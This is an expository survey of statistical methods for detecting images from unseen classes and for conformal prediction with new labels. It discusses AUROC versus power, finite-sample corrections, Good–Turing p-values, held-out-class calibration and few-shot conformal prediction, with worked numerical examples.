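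When known-class images are the positives, setting the threshold is a form of calibration. Rozumnyi and colleagues use 48,365 photographs from ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. With that many photographs, the true type-I error is almost certainly within 0.3 percentage points of 5%. But this error is pooled across classes, and it may be much higher for some of them. Each class has only about 48 photographs, enough to test it separately at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which requires 99.

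### AUROC as average power

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots power against type-I error. If $\beta(\alpha)$ is the power at level $\alpha$ with a very large calibration set, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1\beta(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

which is the power averaged over all levels. It is also the probability that a random unseen-class example scores higher than a random known-class one, with ties counting half. To see why, use the known-class example's score as the threshold. The type-I error of this threshold is uniform between 0 and 1, so the unseen-class example exceeds it with a probability equal to the average power. The 85% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found for digits and letters is therefore an AUROC.

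Few users would accept a level above 10%, but such levels make up nine tenths of the range. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC and very different power at a useful level. Suppose detector A scores 80% of unseen-class examples higher than any known-class example, and the other 20% have the same score distribution as known-class examples. Its power is $0.8+0.2\alpha$. Detector B spreads all unseen-class examples evenly over the top fifth of known-class scores, so their p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.2. Its power is $5\alpha$ up to $\alpha=0.2$ and 1 above that.

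| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| Power at 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| Power at 5% | 81% | 25% |
| Power at 20% | 84% | 100% |
| FPR95, known classes positive | 19% | 75% |
| FPR95, unseen classes positive | 75% | 19% |

At the 1% level, detector A catches 16 times as many unseen-class examples as detector B. The two versions of FPR95 also rank the detectors in opposite orders. A is better for a user who can tolerate few false alarms, and B is better for one who must not miss an unseen-class example.

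Real detectors show the same disagreement between AUROC and power. On the images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, two scores computed from the same network had AUROCs of 70.0% and 83.9% but almost the same power at the 5% level, 33.1% and 33.6%. A third score, based on nearest neighbours, had an AUROC of 78.3% but a power of 24.7%.

### Correcting for a finite test set

A benchmark estimates type-I error from a finite number of known-class examples. Novello and colleagues argue that this can make a detector look better than it is, which matters most when someone must certify it for safety-critical use. They demonstrated the variation by dividing about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. At a nominal level of 10%, the true error rates of these sets closely followed the expected Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

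Their correction applies the calibration-conditional adjustment of Bates and colleagues to the whole curve. For a threshold $\tau$, the estimated type-I error is

$$\widehat{\text{FPR}}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i\le n:S_i\ge\tau\}}{n}.$$

They replace $\widehat{\text{FPR}}(\tau)$ with $h(\widehat{\text{FPR}}(\tau))$, where $h$ is the increasing function that adjusts the p-values. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the corrected value is no lower than the true type-I error at every threshold.

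The conformal AUROC is the area under the curve after this replacement. The conformal FPR95 is the corrected type-I error at the threshold that flags 95% of unseen-class examples.

They recalculated the results of 18 detectors in OpenOOD, a benchmark that groups unseen classes into near and far. Each network was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows results for the detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples, with $\delta=0.01$.

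| Known classes | Unseen classes | AUROC | Corrected | Type-I error at 95% power | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.7% | 89.7% | 34.5% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 93.1% | 92.2% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.8% | 61.3% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.3% | 80.9% | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 81.8% | 80.3% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 93.5% | 92.3% | 26.5% | 29.7% |

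AUROC fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points across all 18 detectors. Novello and colleagues point out that new methods often claim the lead by a fraction of a point. The rankings could still be right. Since $h$ is increasing, the correction cannot change how detectors rank by FPR95 on a given pair of known and unseen sets. Detectors tested on the same images also share part of their sampling error.

A user who needs only one threshold can make a smaller correction. With 10,000 known-class images, an ordinary 99% binomial bound would raise the 34.5% in the first row by 1.1 points, about half as much.

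The effect was much larger on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection data sets, many of them small. AUROC typically fell by 3 to 20 points there at $\delta=0.05$. A few of the published drops look like artefacts. On one data set, one detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.22, while another's fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. The correction at each threshold depends only on the number of known-class examples and the share of them flagged, so a nearly perfect detector should lose little.

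The correction doesn't adjust the estimate of power, so the corrected AUROC isn't a guaranteed lower bound on the true AUROC. When FPR95 is defined as one minus power, most of its sampling error comes from the unseen-class images. Rozumnyi and colleagues have 655 such images and calculate a margin of error of at most 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

That margin treats the images as independent draws, which is reasonable for their set because it covers 522 classes. It is less reasonable for NINCO, which has 5,879 images from only 64 classes (*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). If power varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 64 classes has a standard error of 2.5 points as an estimate of average power on new classes, and adding images of the same 64 classes would not reduce that error.

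### Detection scores in prediction sets

Novello and colleagues also propose the converse, using scores from OOD detection as nonconformity scores for prediction sets. A detection score rates only the input, whereas a prediction set needs a score for each input and class. One that adapts easily is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example lies from the centre of a class relative to the spread of that class. If $h(x)$ is the vector of activations in the network's last hidden layer, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance matrix of these vectors for class $k$,

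$$s(x,k)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_k)^T\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)}.$$

Each score was calibrated on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and used to build prediction sets for another 8,000. The guarantee is the same for every score, so the better score is the one that gives smaller sets. The table gives the average number of labels per set, out of ten, for sets with a single threshold.

| Score | $\alpha=0.5\%$ | $\alpha=1\%$ | $\alpha=5\%$ |
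|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.44 | 1.73 | 1.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.04 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Gram (correlations between activations) | 9.57 | 8.34 | 1.89 |

The Mahalanobis distance gives clearly smaller sets than the softmax at the two strict levels, but the Gram score is nearly useless at those levels. Novello and colleagues present this as a reason to try more detection scores and don't claim that any one is best.

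Their sets are less suitable for detecting unseen classes, because they first convert the class scores into softmax-like proportions. Like the softmax, these proportions can make an example far from all classes look the same as one close to them. Applying the largest-p-value rule to the raw distances $s(x,k)$ avoids this.

### Power on near and far classes

*Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) calls unseen classes "far" if they are clearly distinct from the known ones and "near" if they share visual similarities with them. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a particularly hard near set from errors in ImageNet-1k. They started with validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any known class, and kept those that annotators agreed belonged to a specific class outside the 1,000. One image, originally labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a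 freshwater fish. More than half of the images show close relatives of the class they were originally labelled as.

The table converts their FPR95 figures into power at the 5% level. ResNet50 was trained only on ImageNet-1k labels. EVA02-L is a larger network that was pretrained with self-supervision, then trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled dataset, and finally on ImageNet-1k.

| Unseen set | Power, ResNet50 | Power, EVA02-L | Classes labelled in EVA02-L's earlier training |
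|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 68.6% | 98.8% | Uncertain |
| Textures (far) | 66.3% | 78.8% | Uncertain |
| NINCO (near) | 40.6% | 83.1% | 55 of 64 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 35.9% | 81.2% | All |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | 19.8% | 35.0% | Uncertain |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever of 21 detectors did best on each set, a choice that a user without unseen examples couldn't make. Errors in the test sets have the opposite effect. If an image in an "unseen" set actually shows a known class, a detector that correctly accepts it is scored as having missed an unseen one. On a cleaned sample of Textures, EVA02-L's power rises from 78.8% to 90.3%. *COSTARR* (2025) leaves sets with more than 20% mislabeled images out of its main comparison for the same reason.

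EVA02-L was trained on labelled ImageNet-21k images before it was trained on the 1,000 known classes. ImageNet-21k includes all the ImageNet-OOD classes and, according to *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, 55 of the 64 NINCO classes. EVA02-L's results on these sets therefore don't measure power against classes absent from pretraining. On the nine NINCO classes outside ImageNet-21k, the best detector, a vision transformer with a Mahalanobis score, had an average FPR of 31.7%, or a power of about 68%. Most models did better on the overlapping classes, but the two groups also differ in size and difficulty.

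ResNet50 gives a cleaner but probably too pessimistic estimate, since it is also older and much smaller. Even for this network, the Fi-ImageNet-1k classes may not be entirely new. If the training images contain the same kind of labelling error as the validation images, ResNet50 may have been trained on a few Denison barbs labelled as electric rays.

Overlap between the pretraining classes and the unseen classes may matter less than one would expect. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares two ResNet-50 networks, one pretrained on all of ImageNet and one pretrained without the classes that later served as unseen. Their accuracy differed only marginally. However, the experiment used a small set of office objects and didn't measure power at a fixed type-I error.

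### Networks that learned from captions

Pretraining overlap is hardest to rule out for networks such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text from very large collections. They can score an image by its similarity to the names of the known classes. Some detectors add "negative" names of possible unseen classes and use the share of similarity that goes to the known names,

$$\frac{\sum_{c}a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c}a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m}a(x,\hat t_m)},$$

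where $a(x,t)$ is an exponential function of the similarity between image $x$ and name $t$. A low share means that the image fits the negative names better.

With SigLIP2-g, a network of this type, Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained a power of 28.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k from the known names alone. Power rose to 48.7% when they asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class and added these as negative names, and to 94.0% when they supplied the true names of the unseen classes. The network can therefore distinguish most of these images if it has the right names, but the user has to guess what the unseen classes will be. These classes are absent from the detector's list of known classes, but their names probably occur in the network's training data, so they may not be new to the network.

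Other results with CLIP show a similar gap between near and far classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 60.9% on NINCO and 18.2% on Textures, or a power of 39% and 82% if known classes are the positives. *TINS* (2026) learns negative descriptions at test time. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it reports an FPR95 of 33.4% on near sets and 2.9% on far sets, or a power of 67% and 97% under the same convention. CLIP has very likely seen most of the held-out classes in both studies, since CIFAR-100 and its near sets contain common objects.

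In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly measure what such networks recognise. They pair images with 560 phrases for unusual or recent concepts and count a concept as recognised if its similarity to the image exceeds a threshold. To set each network's threshold conformally, they take the highest similarity to any target phrase for each of 2,000 background images and use the 1,901st smallest of these values. The highest similarity for a new background image from the same mixture then exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%.

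Across 37 networks, the recognition rate ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of images and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset. Whether a class is new can therefore depend on the network. A low rate doesn't prove that a concept was absent from pretraining, because a network can fail to recognise a concept it was trained on.

### Why no test detects every unseen class

If an unseen class has the same score distribution as the known classes, the test's power against it is $\alpha$, as with a random score. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the two score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of scores. A test with type-I error $\alpha$ has power at most $\alpha+D$, so power of 35% at the 5% level requires a distance of at least 0.30.

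A better score can increase $D$ for some classes but not for all possible ones. Divide the inputs into ten regions that each contain 10% of known-class examples. Imagine ten unseen classes, one per region, each distributed like the known-class examples there. If a test flags class $j$ with probability $w_j$, its type-I error is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}w_j.$$

The average power over the ten classes therefore equals the type-I error. At the 5% level, a test that detects half the examples from one class can't detect any from the other nine. A score designed for one of these classes could reach an AUROC of 95% on that class, but the average AUROC of any single score over all ten is exactly 50%. More known-class examples don't help, because they don't show which unseen class will appear.

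Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove general results of this kind in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the extended version of a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected AUROC approaches the best achievable with a given family of scores. The gap must shrink to zero at one common rate for every permitted combination of known and unseen distributions. The algorithm gets independent labelled examples of known classes and no examples of unseen ones. They also prove corresponding results for classification error.

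If the distributions can be anything, overlap between known and unseen classes makes detection unlearnable, as in the ten-region example. Even without overlap, detection using scores from fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a 28-by-28 greyscale image has $256^{784}$ possible values, so the condition offers little reassurance in practice. Fang and colleagues do find that detection is learnable for images when unseen classes differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

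Some of the negative results depend on requiring a common rate for all distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also considers non-uniform learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive. The change doesn't help with the ten overlapping classes, where no amount of known-class data is enough.

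Assumptions about the unseen classes can provide power where known-class data cannot, but only if those assumptions are roughly right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a network trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the known classes.

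## Testing whether a label is new when new labels are expected

A face-recognition system for visitors will keep meeting people it has no photographs of. Unlike letters shown to a digit classifier, these people arrive by the same process as those already on file, who were also new when they first arrived. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, by Xie, Zhou and colleagues, uses this shared process to test whether an example's label is new, meaning that it doesn't occur among the $n$ labelled examples. The test assumes that the new example, together with its unknown label, is exchangeable with the labelled ones, and it allows for infinitely many possible labels.

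The null hypothesis is now "this label is new". A type-I error means treating a new label as a known one, and power is the probability of rejecting "new" when the label is known. The earlier tests limited false alarms on known classes but did not guarantee how many examples from unseen classes they would detect. The reversed test instead limits how often new labels are mistaken for known ones, which is possible because the labelled data show how often new labels have appeared so far.

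### Why ordinary prediction sets fall short

At level $\alpha$, a conformal prediction set should contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but the user can only test labels that occur in the data. The set therefore misses every new label, and its coverage can't exceed $1-P(\text{new})$. Xie and colleagues also prove that its coverage is at least $1-\alpha-P(\text{new})$.

They illustrate the problem with a Dirichlet process, a standard model for labels that never run out. After $n$ examples, the next label is new with probability $\theta/(\theta+n)$, where $\theta$ is a constant. Otherwise it copies the label of a randomly chosen earlier example, so common labels are repeated more often. With $\theta=100$, the next label has a 50% chance of being new after 100 examples, and prediction sets built for 90% coverage achieve between 40% and 50%. The chance of a new label falls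 slowly, to 10% after 900 examples and 1% after 9,900.

Reading an empty set as "new" doesn't restore the guarantee, because a newcomer who resembles somebody on file gets a non-empty set.

### A p-value from labels seen once

The simplest test of the hypothesis "this label is new" uses only the labels. Let $M_1$ be the number of labels that occur exactly once among the $n$ labelled examples. We call the examples with these labels singletons.

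Add the new example to the other $n$, and let $S$ be the number of singletons among all $n+1$. The new example's label is new exactly when the new example is one of these $S$ singletons. By exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ examples is equally likely to be the one that arrived last, so

$$P(\text{new}\mid S)=\frac{S}{n+1}.$$

The user doesn't know $S$, because the new label is hidden. But if the label is new, it matches none of the earlier ones, so all $M_1$ earlier singletons remain singletons and the new example adds one more. Under the null, $S=M_1+1$, which gives the p-value

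$$p=\frac{M_1+1}{n+1}.$$

Its guarantee takes one line:

$$P(p\le u\text{ and new})=E\left[\frac{S}{n+1}\,\mathbf 1\Big\{\frac{S}{n+1}\le u\Big\}\right]\le u.$$

With $n=100$ and $M_1=20$, the p-value is $21/101\approx 0.21$. A 10% test doesn't reject, so the user has to allow for a new label.

The formula closely resembles the Good–Turing estimator, which Good published in 1953. That estimator gives the probability that the next label is new as $M_1/n$, or 20% in this example. This is the fraction of labelled examples whose label would be new to the remaining ones if that example were removed, since only singletons have such labels. The p-value is the same estimate for a data set that already includes the new example as a singleton, so Xie and colleagues call it a conformal Good–Turing p-value.

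This p-value also estimates the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which an ordinary p-value does not. It can do so because whether the next label is new is random, and we can estimate from the data how often new labels occur.

No other p-value computed from the label counts alone can be smaller, unless it is randomised. Suppose some rule gave a value $v$ below $21/101$ for the counts in the example. Take 101 labels in random order, with 21 singletons and the other counts as in the example. The last label is new with probability $21/101$, and whenever it is, the first 100 labels have the same counts as the example, so the rule gives $v$. The probability that $p\le v$ and the last label is new is therefore at least $21/101$, which exceeds $v$, so the rule is invalid.

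### Using the new example's features

The p-value above is the same for every test example because it doesn't depend on the example's features. A test at the 10% level therefore rules out a new label either for every example or for none.

Randomisation makes the test less rigid. The randomised version is

$$p=\frac{1+U}{n+1},$$

where $U$ is a random whole number from 0 to $M_1$. In the running example, $p$ takes one of 21 equally likely values from $1/101$ to $21/101$. A 5% test rejects for the lowest five, so it rules out "new" for 24% of examples. However, it chooses them by lottery and is just as likely to pick a newcomer as somebody on file.

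The feature-based version replaces the lottery with a score $s(x)$ that is large when $x$ would be strange for a new label, for instance because it closely resembles people with many photographs. It counts the singletons that score at least as high as the new example:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{singletons } i: s(X_i)\ge s(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1}.$$

The singletons act as the calibration set because each was the first example of its label. If the new example has a new label, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $M_1+1$ singletons, and the argument above still applies.

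To keep this symmetry, the score must not treat the new example differently from the singletons. Xie and colleagues train it only on examples whose labels occur at least twice. Under the null, neither the singletons nor the new example are among these, so swapping the new example with a singleton leaves the training data unchanged. Their score comes from the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. One score serves all new examples, with no retraining. (The paper's proof reverses the inequality in the formula. Both directions give valid p-values, but only the one shown here gives small p-values to examples that resemble established labels.)

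### Joint and conditional error

The guarantee limits the *joint* probability that the label is new and the test rejects. A conventional type-I error rate is conditional: it is the probability of rejection given that the label is new. The two are related by

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{new})=\frac{P(\text{reject and new})}{P(\text{new})}\le\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{new})}.$$

If 20% of labels are new, a 5% test may miss a quarter of them. If 5% are new, it may miss them all. This happens, for example, with 1,000 labelled examples and 49 singletons. The feature-blind p-value is then $50/1001$, just under 5%, so the test rules out "new" for every example, although about one in twenty has a new label.

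This would be unacceptable for a system that controls a locked door. The user can get a conditional guarantee by ranking the new example among the singletons alone and dividing by $M_1+1$ instead of $n+1$. By the usual rank argument, $P(p\le\alpha\mid\text{new})\le\alpha$. The table compares the two versions for $n=100$ and $M_1=20$.

| Singletons scoring at least as high | Joint p-value | Conditional p-value |
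|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/101 = 0.010 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 2 | 3/101 = 0.030 | 3/21 = 0.143 |
| 4 | 5/101 = 0.050 | 5/21 = 0.238 |
| 10 | 11/101 = 0.109 | 11/21 = 0.524 |
| 20 | 21/101 = 0.208 | 21/21 = 1.000 |

The joint p-value is always the conditional one multiplied by $21/101$, the estimated probability that a label is new. At the 5% level, the joint version rules out "new" when at most four of the 20 singletons score as high as the test example, whereas the conditional version rules it out only when none do. With fewer than 19 singletons, the conditional version can never reject at 5%, for the same reason that a known class needs 19 calibration examples.

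### A prediction set with a placeholder

The joint guarantee protects new labels only weakly, but it is what overall coverage requires. A prediction set fails if the label is new and the set doesn't allow for new labels, or if the label has been seen before and the set omits it. These events can't happen together, so the total error probability is the sum of their joint probabilities.

Xie and colleagues add a placeholder, called a "joker", to stand for every label not yet seen. They use it together with the opposite test, whose null hypothesis is that the label has been seen before. The set for a new example depends on the two tests as follows.

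- If the user can rule out "new" but not "seen", the set is an ordinary conformal set of seen labels.
- If the user can rule out "seen" but not "new", the set contains only the placeholder.
- In all other cases, the set is the ordinary conformal set plus the placeholder.

The user divides the total error $\alpha$ into $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ for the first test, $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$ for the second and $\alpha_{\text{class}}$ for the ordinary set. The final set misses a new label only if the first test wrongly rejects "new". It misses a seen label only if the second test wrongly rejects "seen" or the ordinary set omits the label. Adding up the three bounds gives

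$$P(\text{true label missed})\le\alpha_{\text{new}}+\alpha_{\text{seen}}+\alpha_{\text{class}}=\alpha.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled examples with 100 singletons, so about 10% of labels are new. A user who wants 90% coverage sets $\alpha_{\text{new}}=4\%$, $\alpha_{\text{class}}=6\%$ and $\alpha_{\text{seen}}=0$. The feature-based test drops the new-label placeholder when a test example ranks in the top 40 of 101 places among the singletons. About 40% of examples with new labels therefore get a set without the placeholder, which lowers overall coverage by 4 percentage points. If the ordinary set uses its full 6%, about 93% of examples with seen labels get a set that contains their label. Overall coverage is then 90%, but coverage for examples with new labels is only about 60%.

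The opposite test combines many hypotheses, since a seen label may have occurred once, twice or more often. The p-value for "this label has occurred exactly $k$ times" follows from the same argument as before, with $M_{k+1}$ for the number of labels that occur $k+1$ times:

$$p_k=\frac{(k+1)(M_{k+1}+1)}{n+1}.$$

To reject "seen", the test has to reject every $k$ that occurs in the data. The guarantees here are joint, and the joint errors for $k=1,2,\dots$ add up, so taking the largest p-value needs a correction that it didn't need when each class had its own conditional guarantee. Xie and colleagues therefore fix weights $c_k$ that sum to at most 1 and use the largest $p_k/c_k$. By default, they make $c_k$ proportional to $k^{-1.6}$, because label counts in real data often fall off roughly as a power of $k$.

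This test has little power unless almost every label is new. If 100 labelled examples all have different labels, $p_1=2/101$ and $c_1\approx 0.46$, so the combined p-value is 0.043 and the test rejects "seen" at the 5% level. If just one label occurs twice, the combined p-value rises to 0.20. The experiments use randomised versions of $p_k$, which have somewhat more power.

Allowing for new labels makes prediction sets slightly less precise even when there are no new labels. Suppose there are only ten labels and $n=1{,}000$. At most ten labels can be singletons, so the feature-blind p-value for "new" is at most $11/1001$, or 1.1%. Setting $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ to this value removes the placeholder from every set but leaves only 8.9% of a 10% budget for the ordinary set, which could use the full 10% if we knew in advance that the list of labels was complete.

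### Simulated labels and celebrity faces

Xie and colleagues simulated 2,000 labelled examples from a Dirichlet process, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1,000 and a target of 90% coverage. Each label was a number between 0 and 1, and each example had three features scattered around its label with a standard deviation of about 0.002. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions with 1,000 test examples each.

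At $\theta=1{,}000$, a third of the next labels are new, so ordinary sets can cover at most 67% of them. This maximum falls below the 90% target once $\theta$ exceeds 222. The measured coverage of ordinary sets fell accordingly, while sets with the placeholder stayed at or above the target. They also reached the target for labels seen at most once, although the theory guarantees coverage only on average over all labels.

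The feature-based test removed the placeholder most often. The feature-blind test was much more conservative, and randomising it helped only a little. This is consistent with the formulas. At $\theta=1{,}000$, about 667 of the 2,000 examples should be singletons, so the feature-blind p-value is about 0.33, which is too large to drop the placeholder at any level of 10% or less.

The real data came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Xie and colleagues sampled 2,000 celebrities with all their photographs, converted the faces to features with a pretrained network, and used 2,000 to 6,000 photographs as labelled data. Ordinary prediction sets fell short of the 80% coverage target when the labelled data set was small, while prediction sets with the placeholder met it at every size.

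A rough calculation explains the pattern. The collection has about 20 photographs per person. If everybody had exactly 20, a test photograph would show a new person when none of that person's other 19 photographs was in the labelled data. The probability of this is $0.95^{19}\approx 38\%$ with 2,000 labelled photographs and $0.85^{19}\approx 5\%$ with 6,000. Ordinary sets could therefore cover at most about 62% of test photographs with 2,000 labelled photographs, which is below the target, and about 95% with 6,000, which is well above it.

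Rare labels also affect how the data should be split between training and calibration. If somebody's only photograph goes into the calibration set, the classifier can't learn to recognise that person. Xie and colleagues therefore put every example whose label appears only once into the training set and choose calibration examples from the rest. The calibration examples are then no longer exchangeable with a new one, so the method weights them to correct for the selection. In both experiments this produced smaller prediction sets than a random split. This way of splitting may lower coverage for rare labels, although the guarantee on average coverage still holds.

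The coverage theorem requires the user to fix $\alpha_{\text{new}}$, $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{class}}$ in advance, but in their experiments Xie and colleagues tune them by cross-validation. They look for the division that gives small sets and rarely includes a placeholder when the label has already been seen. As with tuning a score on the calibration set, this can raise the error rate. They acknowledge that the procedure is heuristic, and the evidence for it is that coverage held in these experiments. A user who needs the formal guarantee can choose the division on an earlier data set and keep it fixed.

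### When the data contain no singletons

The method depends on singletons, and curated data often have none. MNIST has thousands of images of every digit, so with 60,000 labelled digits, $M_1=0$ and the p-value for "new" is $1/60001$ for any input. The test therefore rules out "new" even for a letter, which a detector should flag.

The test fails here because the exchangeability assumption is false, not because the formula is wrong. If letters came from the same process as the digits, some would have turned up among 60,000 examples, so the assumption no longer holds once letters appear. The same failure occurs if somebody cleans a face database by deleting everyone with fewer than five photographs, or if a building opens to the public and the share of newcomers suddenly rises. Xie and colleagues distinguish their task from outlier detection for this reason, and suggest that future methods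 could combine the two.

### Calibrating on whole held-out classes

When the data contain no first appearances, a developer can create some by holding out whole classes. Suppose the developer trains a score on the known classes and sets aside $K$ other classes. Let $t(x)$ be large when $x$ looks like a known class, and take one random example from each held-out class. If the next unseen class is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the p-value for "this example comes from an unseen class" is

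$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j\le K:t(X_j)\ge t(x)\}}{K+1}.$$

This is the conditional p-value from above, with $K$ held-out classes in place of $M_1$ singletons. It limits the share of unseen-class examples that the test accepts as known, on average over classes. Singletons are comparable with new labels whenever the examples are exchangeable, but this version needs the classes themselves to be exchangeable. That may not hold, because the developer chose which classes to hold out. If those classes are unusually easy to tell from the known ones, the test will accept more unseen-class examples as known than this limit allows.

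With $K$ held-out classes, the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(K+1)$. Holding out three of the ten digits gives a minimum of 0.25, and a 5% test requires at least 19 held-out classes.

A held-out class usually has hundreds of examples, but pooling examples across classes is safe only if the scores have the same distribution in every class. Suppose there are nine held-out classes with 1,000 images each, and that all images of a class get nearly the same score. The next unseen class looks more familiar than all nine with probability 1/10. When that happens, each of its images gets a pooled p-value of $1/9001$. A test at the 0.1% level would therefore accept at least 10% of unseen-class images as known, a hundred times the nominal rate. The error rate is this high because the 9,000 images provide only nine independent observations of how familiar an unseen class can look.

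The extra examples are still useful if each class counts once. Let $G_j(x)$ be the share of class $j$'s examples that look at least as familiar as $x$. A valid p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}G_j(x)}{K+1}.$$

To see why, suppose we also knew this share for the new class. We could then choose a cut-off so that the average share of examples above it, over all $K+1$ classes, is at most $\alpha$. Because the classes are exchangeable, the expected share for the new class is also at most $\alpha$. In practice we don't know the new class's share, so the formula replaces it with 1, the largest possible value, which can only make rejection harder.

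For instance, suppose there are 19 held-out classes with 500 examples each. The share of examples that look at least as familiar as the new one is 0 in 15 of the classes, and 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the other four. The p-value is $1.5/20=0.075$, so a 5% test doesn't reject. Pooling all 9,500 examples would give $251/9501\approx 0.026$, and the test would reject.

### Conformal methods for new groups and tasks

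Statisticians have studied the same structure as prediction for a new group, such as a new hospital or school. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) notes that predicting for a new group requires stronger exchangeability assumptions than predicting for a new member of an existing group, and cites work by Dunn and colleagues on pooling and subsampling. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) develops conformal prediction under hierarchical exchangeability, which means that neither the order of the groups nor the order of the examples within a group matters. It also describes a version that needs no data splitting but requires so much computation that it is mainly of theoretical interest.

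Group sizes are part of this assumption. If large classes tend to look more familiar than small ones, and all the held-out classes are large, they do not represent a new class with few members well. In its proof, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the test group the size of one of the reference groups and then shows that the groups are exchangeable.

The closest experiments with held-out classes come from few-shot learning, in which a classifier learns new classes from a handful of examples. These experiments calibrate across tasks in the way described above, but they build prediction sets for tasks made up entirely of new classes rather than testing whether a class is new.

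*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier on tasks with ten new classes and 16 examples of each. It compared calibrating on those few examples with calibrating on other tasks. In the second method, each calibration task counts once, so the p-value's denominator is the number of calibration tasks plus one. The table shows the average number of labels per set for miniImageNet photographs and for FewRel sentences, where the label is the relation between two people, places or things.

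| Target coverage | Photographs, same task | Photographs, other tasks | Sentences, same task | Sentences, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 | 10.00 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

With a 95% coverage target, calibration within the task always returns all ten labels, because 16 examples per class make the smallest possible p-value 1/17, or 5.9%, and a 5% test can't reject any label. Calibration on other tasks avoids this limit and achieved 95% coverage on average.

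With few calibration tasks, the sets cover the true value more often than the target requires. In a third experiment, Fisch and colleagues predicted the activity of molecules in 44 laboratory assays. If each trial calibrated on the other 43 assays, the correction would raise a 95% target to $0.95\times 44/43\approx 97.2\%$ and a 70% target to 71.6%. Measured coverage was 97% and 72%.

Their guarantee averages over tasks, so coverage on a particular task can be much lower. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) aim for at most 10% error on at least 90% of new tasks. Their method finds a threshold for each calibration task, then picks a final threshold that is conservative enough for most of them. This method met the criterion on miniImageNet, while pooling the calibration examples from all tasks did not.

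However, the calibration tasks in that experiment provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Park and colleagues used 500 tasks with 2,500 calibration examples each, or 1.25 million examples in total. For each task, they chose five classes at random from the same 16. Each class has 600 images, so the 1.25 million examples include at most 9,600 different photographs. They drew the test tasks from 20 other classes.

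They also set the probability of misleading calibration data to 1 in 100,000. With their settings, this requires at least 225 independent tasks, because $0.95^{225}$ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.00001. Sixteen classes provide only three five-class tasks that don't overlap. The test results show that the method worked on these 20 classes, but they don't support such high confidence about classes in general. That would require more held-out classes, and drawing more tasks from the same 16 would not help.
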